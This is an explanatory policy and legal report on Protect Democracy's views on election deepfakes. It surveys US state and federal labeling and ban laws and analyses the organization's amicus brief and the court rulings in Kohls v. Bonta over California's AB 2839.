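# Protect Democracy's policy proposals on deepfakes and synthetic media

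## Protect Democracy, election deepfakes and the laws aimed at them

Protect Democracy is a US nonprofit that works to keep American government from becoming more authoritarian. According to its recruitment notice, former senior officials of the White House Counsel's Office and the Department of Justice founded it in early 2017. On its *About Us* page, it calls itself cross-ideological and reports having more than 100 staff and working in more than 20 states. The name covers two sister organizations. Protect Democracy Project, a charity, does research, public education and litigation, while Protect Democracy United has a tax status that leaves it freer to lobby legislatures.

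Protect Democracy set out its views on faked media in elections mainly in three documents: a November 2023 analysis of the threat, recommendations to AI platforms for the 2024 elections, and an amicus brief offered in September 2024 to the federal court hearing *Kohls v. Bonta*, a challenge to California's election-deepfake law AB 2839. An amicus is a non-party that wants to help the court, and Protect Democracy supported neither side. A short March 2024 article praising a Wisconsin law is the closest the organization has come to telling legislators which statute to copy.

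### Terms

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that software, including AI, has generated or altered. "Deepfake" is a narrower term. Protect Democracy's *Amicus Brief in Support of Neither Party* (2024) defines it as content that someone has deliberately created or modified by digital means so that a reasonable person would wrongly take it for an authentic record. The brief acknowledges that the term usually requires the use of AI, but its own definition does not, so a skilful edit in ordinary software counts. The definition also excludes much AI-made campaign material, because viewers wouldn't believe it was authentic. The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) describes a California ad from July 2026 that shows Governor Gavin Newsom operating a robotic party machine that picks his successor. Hardly anyone would mistake the ad for real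 footage.

The liar's dividend is the advantage a dishonest speaker gains when fakes are so common that people dismiss real evidence as fake. A politician caught on a real recording can benefit because people know recordings can be forged, even if no fake has deceived anyone.

A plaintiff who brings a facial challenge argues that a law is invalid in general, while one who brings an as-applied challenge argues only that the state may not enforce it against particular speech or a particular person. Under strict scrutiny, a law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Courts use a less demanding test, exacting scrutiny, for election disclosure rules, which must bear a substantial relation to an important interest and be narrowly tailored.

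### The November 2023 analysis

A year before the 2024 presidential election, Protect Democracy's *How generative AI could make existing election threats even worse* (2023) argued that AI "currently remains an amplifier of threats rather than a new root cause."

Since 2020, the underlying models had become much better and far more people could use them, so almost anyone could cheaply make realistic fakes in every format. How people accessed a model also mattered, because it determined who could refuse a harmful request. Someone using ChatGPT works under OpenAI's policies, but someone who downloads an open model such as Meta's LLaMA-2 can modify it and get around the safeguards.

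Those fakes would exploit existing weaknesses. Election offices were short of money and overwhelmed with public-records requests, which a language model can write in bulk. A small number of persuadable voters in a few swing states can decide a national race. Earlier voter suppression campaigns had used robocalls against marginalized communities, and a cloned voice of a trusted local leader would make such calls more convincing. Social media companies had laid off some of the staff who handled election safeguards, and audiences had spread across newer platforms. Russia, Iran and China had their own reasons to interfere.

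Protect Democracy illustrated the argument with a Twitter user who claimed to have shredded a box of Republican ballots during a Kentucky election for governor. (The organization dates the election to 2018, but Kentucky held it in 2019.) The post spread widely and fed mistrust of the result, but it had no pictures and its effect was limited. The organization then showed two synthetic images, one from an early 2021 model and a much better one from late 2023, and asked whether the post would have done more damage with an image as good as the second. The question is fair, and the example shows that this kind of lie predates the technology, but Protect Democracy did not measure how much a picture adds, either here or in the rest of its analysis.

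Protect Democracy applied the same reasoning to the "fake October surprise", a convincing deepfake released in the last days of a campaign to change votes and perhaps the outcome. It did not rule this out, but worried that people preparing for one dramatic forgery would neglect less dramatic uses, such as false records of ballot counts, doctored surveillance footage of drop boxes, and audio messages with wrong polling instructions. It expected AI to do the most harm by scaling up methods that interferers had already tested, and it expected some of that harm to come after election day.

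A case that fit Protect Democracy's earlier argument soon followed. In January 2024, thousands of likely Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a robocall in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to bother voting in the primary. The call used new technology for an old suppression tactic. When Protect Democracy described the episode to the court eight months later, it also cited a deepfake released late in Slovakia's 2023 election as "possibly impacting its outcome". That example is much closer to the October surprise it had told readers not to dwell on. The two positions are compatible, but the emphasis had changed, as one might expect in a brief about why states have an interest in regulating.

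The amplifier thesis is also hard to refute, because almost any AI-assisted attack can be described as a stronger version of an old one. The liar's dividend fits the thesis poorly. Protect Democracy listed it among the existing vulnerabilities, but also observed that audiences had until then been less inclined to doubt sound and pictures, and that synthetic content would change this. A general loss of trust in recordings looks like more than a worsening of an old problem. Protect Democracy still quotes the 2023 thesis on the page for its current AI programme, the *AI for Democracy Action Lab*, but it now describes the erosion of trust and shared reality as perhaps the biggest threat that misuse of AI poses to democracy.

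Protect Democracy saw openings for remedies at three stages, from the production of synthetic content to its consumption. At production, developers can restrict what users may ask of a model and what it returns. At distribution, provenance tools can trace where a file came from and help identify both synthetic and authentic material. At consumption, educators and officials can prepare voters for what they are about to see. Protect Democracy's practical suggestions were training for election officials, digital signatures for campaigns and journalists, and "pre-bunking", which means warning people about a false claim before they encounter it. The analysis doesn't call for a particular statute, which was probably realistic with primaries less than two months away.

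### State laws

Protect Democracy called for a statute in March 2024, after Wisconsin's governor signed Assembly Bill 664. In *Three reasons Wisconsin's approach to AI is a model for other states*, it praised the bill's sponsors for working across party lines and approved of the bill's focus on audio and video, the formats people are most used to trusting. Its third reason was that a duty to disclose raises First Amendment questions that are "fewer and less concerning" than those raised by bans, "no matter how narrow".

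Hurley (2024) summarized the Wisconsin law for the state's legislators in *Disclosure of Artificial Intelligence Used in Political Advertising*. An audio or video communication must carry a disclosure if generative AI substantially produced any of its content and it advocates for a candidate, an issue or a side in a referendum. The state Ethics Commission investigates violations, each of which can cost up to $1,000. Broadcasters and other carriers are exempt from liability.

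Wisconsin's law has a different target from the deepfakes described in the brief. It requires a label on AI content whether or not the content would fool anyone, but not on a deceptive edit made without generative AI. The law would also do little about the Kentucky example, because a picture of shredded ballots is neither audio nor video, and a post that doesn't urge people to vote a certain way would probably not count as advocacy. Protect Democracy called the law a logical first step but no silver bullet.

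Most states have also chosen labels over prohibitions. Label laws are the most common type, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). California's AB 2355, a separate law from AB 2839, requires political committees to use the wording "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", as quoted in WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media*. Colorado also requires the file's metadata to include the disclosure, the identity of the tool and the time of creation, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Legislators probably prefer labels because they fear that a court will strike down a prohibition, according to R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. Protect Democracy prefers labels for the same reason.

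Many laws apply only near an election. According to MultiState, the usual window is 90 days, though Texas uses 30, and Colorado starts 60 days before a primary and 90 before a general election. These windows limit the burden on speech, but laws that stop applying on election day don't cover the forged tallies and other post-election fakes that worried Protect Democracy in 2023. California's AB 2839 was unusual because it covered some content until 60 days after the vote.

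A few states prohibit deceptive deepfakes even with a label. Ryan (2026), in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, counted four such states in July 2026, and MultiState includes Maryland, Minnesota and Texas among them. Power (2024), in *Regulating the Use of AI in Elections*, told Montana legislators that Minnesota's 2023 law barred deepfakes published without the depicted person's consent and with intent to harm a candidate, applied for 90 days before an election, and carried both civil and criminal penalties. Across the country, penalties range from small fines to felony convictions and jail, and states differ on who may sue. Most states exempt satire and news reporting in some form.

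The number of states with such laws has grown quickly. In September 2024 Protect Democracy told the court that nineteen had legislated, relying on a tally by the advocacy group Public Citizen. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* counted 28 by January 2026. At the end of July Ryan counted 33, while MultiState counted 31 that same month. Public Citizen's *Tracker* also listed 33 states with enacted laws as of October 21, 2026. Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee and Vermont joined during 2026.

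Two of the 33 states no longer have a law in force: Massachusetts's expired in early 2025, and a court struck down Hawaii's. California remains on the list, although a federal district court struck down its AB 2839 in August 2025, a ruling the state has appealed. Another California election-deepfake bill, AB 502, became law in September 2026.

### Federal proposals

*AI Restrictions in Political Ads* advised campaigns that, as of June 2026, federal law did not yet regulate AI deepfakes in political advertising. The three main efforts to change or clarify that have stalled or achieved little.

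The principal bill is the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, reintroduced it on March 31, 2025 with two Republican and two Democratic colleagues, according to the text of the U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025). It would prohibit knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio or visual media of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money, with certain exceptions, according to The Lobby News' *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025). The Senate sent it to the Committee on Rules and Administration, where it remained in mid-2026. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) also lists a House companion, H.R. 5272. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

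Protect Democracy listed an earlier version of this bill in its 2024 brief, along with the nineteen state laws, only as evidence that legislators at every level were looking for an answer. It appears to have published neither an endorsement of nor an objection to either version. The bill is a ban, an approach that Protect Democracy had found constitutionally riskier than disclosure six months before the brief.

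The proposal closest to Protect Democracy's stated preference came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting. In July 2024 the FCC proposed requiring radio and television stations, and cable and satellite operators that originate programming, to disclose AI-generated content in political ads both on air and in their public political files. The proposed rule covered issue ads as well as candidates' ads, and the commission stressed that it was not proposing to ban or restrict AI content (Federal Register, 2024). It defined AI-generated content very broadly, to include any image, audio or video that a "machine-based system" had generated to depict a person or event. The rule would not have covered ads that run only online.

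Brendan Carr, then the commission's senior Republican, dissented. He argued that the plan echoed a Democratic National Committee initiative and would regulate political speech "at the eleventh hour" (Carr, *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, 2024). In October 2024, he predicted that no rule would arrive before the election (Neenan, *AI in Political Ads Rule Unlikely Before Election*, 2024). He became chairman in January 2025. By October 2026, the FCC was considering a request to loosen its rules on political robocalls, including calls with AI-generated voices, according to ABC News (*FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, 2026).

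The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, took up the question after Public Citizen petitioned it in July 2023, and received more than 2,000 comments. On September 19, 2024, the commissioners declined to write a new regulation and instead issued an interpretive rule, which FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes. They said the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation is technology neutral and already covers AI. But that ban only stops candidates and their agents from posing as an opponent in a damaging way, and anyone from posing as a campaign to solicit contributions. It does not cover a private person who fakes a candidate's voice without asking for money.

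The FEC has been unable to enforce even this much because it lacks a quorum. It needs four votes to act and has been without a quorum since May 1, 2025, its lawyers told a court in April 2026 in the FEC's *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026). Without one, it can neither issue rules nor enforce campaign finance law, the Congressional Research Service notes, although the Justice Department can still prosecute crimes. Senate confirmation of two nominees would restore the quorum, according to Perkins Coie's *Federal Election Commission Poised to Regain Quorum*.

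There is no known Protect Democracy comment on the FCC or FEC proposal, though one may be in the agencies' dockets. That absence is therefore weaker evidence that the group stayed silent than its lack of any published statement on the Senate bill.

Federal preemption, in which federal action overrides state law, could matter more than any of these proposals because it could undo the state laws themselves. In May 2025 a House committee approved a ten-year bar on enforcing state laws that govern AI systems. More than a hundred organizations objected in a letter, National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The signers included the Brennan Center, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Public Citizen, but not Protect Democracy. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 (Center for American Progress, 2025). Supporters then failed to get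 similar language into the annual defense bill, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. Issue One, another democracy group, condemned both efforts. Public Citizen had warned that preemption through either the defense bill or an executive order would roll back protections against election deepfakes.

Under the order, the Commerce Department was to name "onerous" state AI laws and make the states that have them ineligible for certain broadband funds, but it had published neither the list nor the funding notice by June 2026, according to Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Protect Democracy seems to have said nothing about preemption in connection with deepfakes, and its AI lab's page does not mention preemption. Its brief opens by praising the states as laboratories for hard and novel legal problems, which suggests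 it might side with the states. But it wrote that passage to defend state experiments against a constitutional challenge, months before Congress took up the moratorium.

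## The argument that states may require labels

Protect Democracy defended label laws in a case that began with a parody. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr. Reagan", published a mock campaign ad in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk's repost drew more than 100 million views, and Governor Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in such an ad should be illegal. Newsom signed AB 2839 on September 17, and Kohls sued the same day, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024).

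### What AB 2839 prohibited

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) barred anyone from knowingly distributing, "with malice", an election communication that contained materially deceptive content. The statute defined such content much as the brief defines a deepfake, but limited it to audio and visual media and excluded minor changes, such as adjusting the brightness or removing background noise. Distributors acted with malice if they knew the content was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, even without ill will. The ban covered unpaid posts as well as paid advertising.

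The law applied to four kinds of depiction, each with its own test of harm:

| What the content falsely depicts | What it must be reasonably likely to do | When the ban applied |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate | Harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects | 120 days before an election |
| An elected official, in connection with an election | Harm a candidate in that way, or falsely undermine confidence in an outcome | 120 days before an election |
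| An elections official, in connection with an election | Falsely undermine confidence in an outcome | 120 days before to 60 days after |
| A voting machine, ballot, voting site or other equipment | Falsely undermine confidence in an outcome | 120 days before to 60 days after |

The last row could cover a forged picture of shredded ballots, which Wisconsin's law would miss.

Two groups could avoid the ban by adding a label. Candidates could publish fakes of themselves if the content carried the words "This video has been manipulated" (or "image" or "audio"). Makers of satire or parody had to use a longer label, "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". The label had to be at least as large as the largest other text in the picture and stay on screen for the whole video. In an audio recording, a speaker had to read it at the beginning and end, and at least every two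 minutes if the recording was longer than two minutes.

News organizations could show deceptive content if they made clear that it was not real, and the law did not make online platforms liable for what their users posted. Anyone suing under the law had to prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

### Why Protect Democracy supported neither side

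Kohls asked for an order barring California from enforcing AB 2839 against anyone. He argued in his motion that the law was unconstitutional because it regulated political speech for a purpose other than avoiding corruption. He relied mainly on *FEC v. Ted Cruz for Senate*, a 2022 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on how much post-election money a campaign could use to repay its candidate's personal loans.

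Protect Democracy filed its brief on September 27, three days before the scheduled hearing, largely to stop the court from accepting that argument. A label on a deepfake informs voters but does not prevent bribery, so a ruling that states may require disclosure only to prevent corruption would have threatened every state disclosure law. The organization could accept a victory for Kohls on narrower grounds. In announcing the brief, Protect Democracy (2024) said that too broad a reading of the First Amendment "could hamstring legislators around the country".

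Protect Democracy's brief was neutral in that it never said AB 2839 was constitutional, only that the law probably had some legitimate applications. But nearly everything in the brief helps the state, and it describes the law on facial challenges as putting "a thumb on the scale" against Kohls.

### The argument

Protect Democracy began with the burden on a plaintiff who brings a facial challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on social media, the Supreme Court told lower courts to work out what a law covers and which of its applications violate the First Amendment. The law fails only if those applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. Kohls therefore could not win just by showing that California may not punish his parodies. Protect Democracy argued that some applications would raise no First Amendment problem, because the Constitution does not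 protect fraud, true threats or defamation.

The state needs a good enough reason to regulate deepfakes that the First Amendment does protect. The brief's answer to Kohls on this point is strong. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), which upheld a ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place, the Supreme Court recognized a compelling interest in protecting voters from confusion and undue influence. *Eu v. San Francisco County Democratic Central Committee* (1989) recognized a legitimate interest in an informed electorate. California lost *Eu*, so the case is better evidence that the interest exists than that it will be enough to uphold a law. Protect Democracy also pointed out that the Cruz case concerned a cap on the use of money, and that the Court has treated disclosure as a less restrictive alternative to caps.

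The brief then overstated what *Burson* supports. Protect Democracy argued that a state protecting its elections faces "lessened scrutiny" and need not prove a rule's effects empirically, because elections differ, a rerun cannot repair a tainted election, and legislators should not have to wait for the damage. But the passage it relied on comes from a plurality opinion, which a majority of the justices did not join. Footnote 11 of that opinion restricts the lighter burden of proof to speech that threatens to interfere with the act of voting itself, as when overcrowded ballots confuse voters or campaigners physically get in their way. The footnote requires more specific findings for rules aimed at intangible "influence", such as the ban on election-day editorials that the Court struck down in 1966.

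Most deepfakes of candidates work by influencing voters. A cloned voice that gives voters the wrong polling place comes much closer to interfering with voting, but AB 2839 covered false voting instructions only if they were also likely to hurt a candidate or undermine confidence in the outcome. *Burson* better supports the brief's separate point that election rules need not be "perfectly tailored". The Supreme Court repeated that phrase in 2015 when it upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money.

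The argument for labels rests mainly on *Citizens United* (2010), which freed corporate election spending but also upheld rules requiring sponsors of election ads to identify themselves and disclose their funding. The Court applied exacting scrutiny, which is less demanding than strict scrutiny, and held that the public's interest in knowing who is speaking shortly before an election was enough by itself to justify those rules. Protect Democracy also cited cases on the disclosure of lobbying and of foreign political propaganda, and argued that a deepfake label also helps voters give a message its proper weight.

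The analogy is reasonable but imperfect. A sponsorship notice identifies the speaker, whereas the label "This video has been manipulated" only warns viewers that the person on screen may not have said these words. The label also comments on the message itself, which speakers may resent more than having to give their names. The burdens differ too, since the notice in *Citizens United* had to stay on screen for at least four seconds, while AB 2839 required a label in the largest type for the whole video.

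Protect Democracy also cited the government interests behind laws against impersonation. Federal law prohibits posing as a federal official, and the Supreme Court has said that such laws protect the integrity of government. California, New York and Texas also prohibit some harmful impersonations of private people. When defendants in New York and Texas argued that those laws might apply to parodies, courts upheld the laws and left parodists to defend themselves case by case.

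Protect Democracy argued that AB 2839 was narrower than the federal impersonation law because it applied only to impersonations likely to harm a reputation or undermine confidence in an election result. It cited *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), under which a government may restrict only part of an unprotected category of speech if it does so for the same reason that the whole category is unprotected. For example, a government may specifically punish threats against the president.

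Protect Democracy concluded from these interests that labels "may often be the least restrictive means" of protecting voters, reputations and the workings of government. The hedge is sensible, but the brief should have compared labels with the alternatives. It did not address Kohls's earlier argument that counterspeech, in which other people answer a false video with true information, would restrict speech less than the law did.

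### A labeling law or a ban?

Protect Democracy developed this argument for disclosure laws and treated AB 2839 as one. The announcement calls AB 2839 a "labeling law" and says people who publish deceptive deepfakes must label them. The brief refers to "disclosure laws, like AB 2839".

The statute's text does not support that description. Suppose that three weeks before an election, a campaign publishes a realistic AI video of its opponent taking a bribe, with the words "This video has been manipulated" displayed throughout in the largest type. The exemption for self-portrayals does not apply because the video shows someone else, and the exemption for parody does not apply because the video is neither satire nor parody. The label therefore does not exempt the campaign.

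The campaign could argue that the law does not cover the labeled video, since a reasonable person who reads the label will not think the video is authentic. Courts might reject that argument because they usually avoid readings that make parts of a statute redundant. If any clear label put a video outside the law, the Legislature would not have needed separate exemptions for labeled parodies and labeled self-portrayals.

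California already had a law of the kind Protect Democracy described. The older law prohibited certain deceptive media about a candidate within 60 days of an election, unless the media carried a disclosure that it had been manipulated, according to the digest printed with the California Legislature's bill. The labeled bribe video would have been legal under that law. The older law would have expired at the start of 2027, but a bill that Newsom signed in September 2026 extends it to 2031, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new laws to protect California elections from Trump interference* (2026).

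Even the official digest of AB 502, the 2026 law that amended AB 2839, mistakenly describes AB 2839 as exempting any election communication with a disclosure, in the text published by CalMatters (2026). The mistake matters here because *Citizens United* supports rules that add information to speech people remain free to publish. The brief is therefore a better defense of California's older law, or of Wisconsin's, than of the statute before the court.

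### The October 2024 injunction

Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 on October 2, 2024, without mentioning Protect Democracy's brief. He followed the method in *Moody* and concluded that the law's illegitimate applications far outnumbered its legitimate ones. He also accepted that California has a compelling interest in free and fair elections, so he did not adopt the theory that preventing corruption is the only interest that qualifies as compelling.

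The district court applied strict scrutiny to AB 2839 because the law singled out speech about elections and separated acceptable from unacceptable content by its truth. Mendez called most of the statute "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The state lost because it had less restrictive alternatives, namely counterspeech and existing privacy, copyright and defamation law, which already gives people some recourse against altered depictions.

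Mendez then considered the parody label separately. A parodist whose video contained a large title had to display an eleven-word disclosure in type at least as large for the whole video. On Kohls's video, the label would have covered the entire frame. The state argued for exacting scrutiny, as Protect Democracy had for disclosure laws generally, but Mendez found that a label that large would fail even that test.

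The district court described the labeling rules in the exemptions as a less restrictive approach that, "if narrowly tailored enough, could pass constitutional muster". This is the closest either ruling comes to Protect Democracy's position, but it is a passing remark in a preliminary order and does not bind other courts.

Mendez also left the audio-only label rule in force, because a short spoken notice at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes seemed reasonable to him. The surviving rule seems to have required nothing of anyone, because it set out how to qualify for an exemption from a ban that the state could no longer enforce. California did not appeal this order, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by the legal group representing Kohls.

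### The August 2025 ruling

By the final ruling, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and a commentator, Kelly Chang Rickert, had joined Kohls as plaintiffs. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) held all of AB 2839 unconstitutional. It cites a brief by the Electronic Privacy Information Center supporting the state, but does not cite Protect Democracy's brief.

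Mendez ruled on the state's interests as Protect Democracy had wanted, relying on *Burson* and *Eu* and accepting evidence that political deepfakes can change voters' behavior and reduce their trust in results. But he did not give the state the lighter burden of proof that Protect Democracy had found in *Burson*. California's expert said that deepfakes leave a lasting impression and spread too fast for governments to counter. The plaintiffs' expert said that fact-checking tools already work at scale, citing X's chatbot Grok and Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts. The district court ruled for the plaintiffs because the state had not shown that such alternatives would fail.

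Mendez also rejected exacting scrutiny for the parody label. He saw little resemblance to campaign finance and cited the Ninth Circuit's September 2024 decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, under which even a pure transparency rule faces strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial speech. The Ninth Circuit hears federal appeals from California, and it issued the decision about three weeks before Protect Democracy filed its brief, but the brief does not discuss it. That is a serious omission, because the decision threatens the legal test on which the argument for labels depends, even for a much smaller label.

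The weighing required by *Moody* no longer helped the state either, because the district court treated AB 2839 as discriminating by viewpoint. The law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered one. Relying on the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Iancu v. Brunetti*, Mendez held that such a law is invalid no matter how many acceptable applications it has. Protect Democracy had presented the law's focus on harmful impersonations as a strength. Mendez also found the law too vague, because the same fake video might please a candidate's base and alienate other voters. The state's lawyer would not say whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video.

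California asked Judge Mendez to remove the font-size rule and keep the rest of the parody exemption. He refused, and this time he also struck down the audio rule, which applied only to candidates portraying themselves. He reasoned that without the rest of the statute, the label rules would have burdened those candidates and parodists while leaving more harmful fakes unlabeled. That reasoning confirms that AB 2839 was not a general labeling law, and suggests that a law requiring labels on all deceptive fakes would avoid that objection, though it would still face strict scrutiny under the same ruling. Mendez suggested several narrower measures, including a ban on false statements about when and where to vote, but did not repeat his earlier remark that labels might pass.

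The final injunction protects only the named plaintiffs, whereas the preliminary one had stopped state officials from enforcing most of the law against anyone. Mendez did not explain the change, but two months earlier the Supreme Court had restricted injunctions that protect people who are not part of a case.

### The appeal and the 2026 rewrite

California's appeal was still pending in March 2026, when a law professor urged the Ninth Circuit to affirm (Weaver (2026), in *Brief of Professor Russell L. Weaver as Amicus Curiae*). The appeal seems to include the judgment on AB 2655, California's law on platforms, because X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* lists X and the video site Rumble, which were not parties to the AB 2839 ruling. The brief also lists the three AB 2839 plaintiffs, but it is unclear whether the appeal includes that judgment too. There is no known decision.

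Meanwhile, the Legislature amended AB 2839 through AB 502. Early versions published by CalMatters show that AB 502 began as a bill about using certified instead of registered mail for election notices, before legislators replaced its contents. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 502 (Pellerin)* (2025) describes the June 2025 version as a response to the 2024 injunction and lists the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the First Amendment Coalition as opponents. Newsom signed the final version on September 19, 2026, and LegiScan's *CA AB502* (2026) records that it took effect immediately, in time for the November election.

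The new version addresses several of the court's objections. The ban now starts 30 days before an election instead of 120, and ends 38 days afterwards for content about election officials and voting equipment. A video label need only be 4 percent of the picture's height or width, whichever is less. Satire needs no label if a reasonable person would recognize it as satire. The test is now whether content would be material to voters' decisions or to public confidence in an election, according to the text published by CalMatters. This test can cover flattering fakes as well as damaging ones, so it may reduce the viewpoint problem.

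The rewrite could make any appeal over the old text moot. It does not turn the statute into a labeling law, because the exemption for labeled content that isn't satire still covers only candidates who portray themselves. The campaign with the labeled video of its opponent taking a bribe would be exempt under neither AB 2839 nor AB 502.

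## Unprotected deepfakes, parody and the right to sue

Protect Democracy's second argument was that many political deepfakes fall outside the First Amendment's protection. The brief gives one example each of fraud, a true threat and defamation, and says the same reasoning applies to incitement, obscenity and speech that is part of a crime.

### Three examples

In the fraud example, a fake vice-presidential candidate asks viewers to donate through a link that sends the money to the opposing campaign. Protect Democracy cited *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), under which a state suing a fundraiser for fraud must prove that the fundraiser knowingly misstated an important fact, intended to mislead listeners and succeeded. The fake video meets that test once a viewer donates.

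It is less clear that AB 2839 would have covered a fake video of a candidate asking for money. The law required that a fake of a candidate be likely to damage a candidate. A request for money is not damaging in itself, so a court would have to treat the diverted donations as the harm. Federal law already prohibits posing as a campaign to solicit contributions, so the state would gain little from interpreting AB 2839 broadly enough to cover such videos.

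Protect Democracy's example of a threat is a deepfake of a presidential candidate announcing that in-person voters will be "mandatorily vaccinated". Under *Virginia v. Black* (2003), a true threat is a serious expression of intent to commit unlawful violence against a person or group. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court added that the speaker must at least recklessly disregard the risk that people will find the words threatening. For the vaccination example, Protect Democracy relied on *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation v. Wohl* (2023), a federal trial court's ruling against the men behind a 2020 robocall. The call warned Black voters that, among other things, voting by mail could expose them to mandatory vaccination.

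The facts of *Wohl* closely match the example, but the example is doubtful under *Black*. Mandatory vaccination need not involve force, and governments have lawfully required it. The fake also attributes the plan to a candidate, who may have no power to carry it out. Elsewhere in its brief, Protect Democracy cites a better authority, *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), in which the Supreme Court said that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A false claim about what happens to people who vote in person comes close to that.

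The defamation example is the strongest. In it, an election official appears to confess to throwing away one party's ballots, and the publisher knows the official never did so. Defamation generally requires the defendant to communicate to others a false statement of fact about an identifiable person that damages that person's reputation. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official must also prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The fake confession meets every element. California law treats it as defamatory on its face because it accuses the official of a crime. AB 2839 required the same level of fault as *Sullivan*.

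That result depends on the official being identifiable. A forged picture of shredded ballots isn't defamatory if it doesn't point to a particular person, although AB 2839 covered such pictures too.

### The court's answer

Judge Mendez never considered these examples. In *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief*, Langford, Schneidman and Parreno (2024) asked him on Protect Democracy's behalf to accept the brief. Kohls's lawyer objected that it came too late for his small nonprofit to answer fairly, but offered to consent to an amicus brief at a later stage. According to the court's docket, Mendez denied the motion the day Protect Democracy filed it, so neither of his rulings mentions the brief. In 2025 he accepted briefs from the technology trade group NetChoice, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Campaign Legal Center. The docket shows no second attempt by Protect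 Democracy to file a brief up to the August 2025 hearing.

Mendez was therefore answering a similar argument from California, which relied on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). The Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military honors in that case. It refused to treat a statement as unprotected merely because it is false, but accepted that governments may punish some lies that cause specific harm, such as lying to officials about official matters or impersonating a government officer. California said that AB 2839 likewise punished only knowing lies that cause tangible harm to elections.

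The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the comparison in October 2024. Harm to "electoral integrity" was not among the harms in *Alvarez*, and AB 2839 required only a reasonable likelihood of harm, not actual harm. Defamation law protects reputations, whereas AB 2839 also protected a candidate's "electoral prospects", which Judge Mendez called amorphous. He feared that even AI-generated estimates of voter turnout could break the law by undermining confidence in a result. That example is strained, since the statute covered only media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record.

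Mendez also went too far in writing that AB 2839 "implicates none of the legally cognizable harms recognized by *Alvarez*". The fake confession is a counterexample. In its final ruling of August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California conceded that the law could constitutionally be applied to fraud or defamation. But fraud requires someone to rely on the lie or suffer injury, and AB 2839 required neither. EPIC's *Kohls v. Bonta Amicus Brief* (2025) had defended the law more broadly, comparing it to bans on impersonating officials and on using a person's name or likeness without permission. Mendez quoted EPIC's admission that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly".

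Protect Democracy was right that AB 2839 covered some unprotected speech. But three hypothetical videos can't show how much, and the proportion stopped mattering once Mendez held in his final ruling that the law discriminated by viewpoint.

Mendez's point in 2024, that victims can already sue under existing law, also applies to these examples. The more clearly a deepfake meets the definition of defamation, the less the state needs a new statute to punish it. Protect Democracy could have answered that existing remedies are slow. A defamation verdict usually comes long after the election, and courts rarely order a publisher to take down an alleged libel before trial. That argument supports a narrow law with a faster remedy for fraud, defamation and lies about voting procedures, but it is a much weaker argument for a statute as broad as AB 2839.

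### Protecting parody

Protect Democracy thought Kohls would have "two ready responses" if anyone sued him. He could argue that AB 2839 did not cover his videos because no reasonable person would believe they were authentic. If the court disagreed and required a label, he could argue that the First Amendment protected his particular videos from that requirement.

Both defenses are modeled on *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), in which a televangelist sued over a mock advertisement about him. The Supreme Court ruled for the magazine because readers could not reasonably have understood the advertisement as describing actual facts. The brief also offered the district court a narrow interpretation of AB 2839, based on *Golb v. Attorney General of New York* (2017). Raphael Golb had sent emails in the names of his father's academic rivals. The appeals court distinguished parody from impersonation,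 reasoning that "parody depends on somebody getting the joke", whereas someone who intends to fool everyone is committing a hoax.

These tests don't quite match. Under *Golb*, a parody remains a parody even if some people miss the joke. AB 2839's test was whether the content would seem authentic to a reasonable person, and a good voice clone can make a joke sound real. California told the court in 2024 that a voter who saw the Harris video could have thought it was real. By 2025 the state was arguing that the plaintiffs' humor fell outside the definition, but Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken their videos for authentic ones. He concluded that the law covered the videos.

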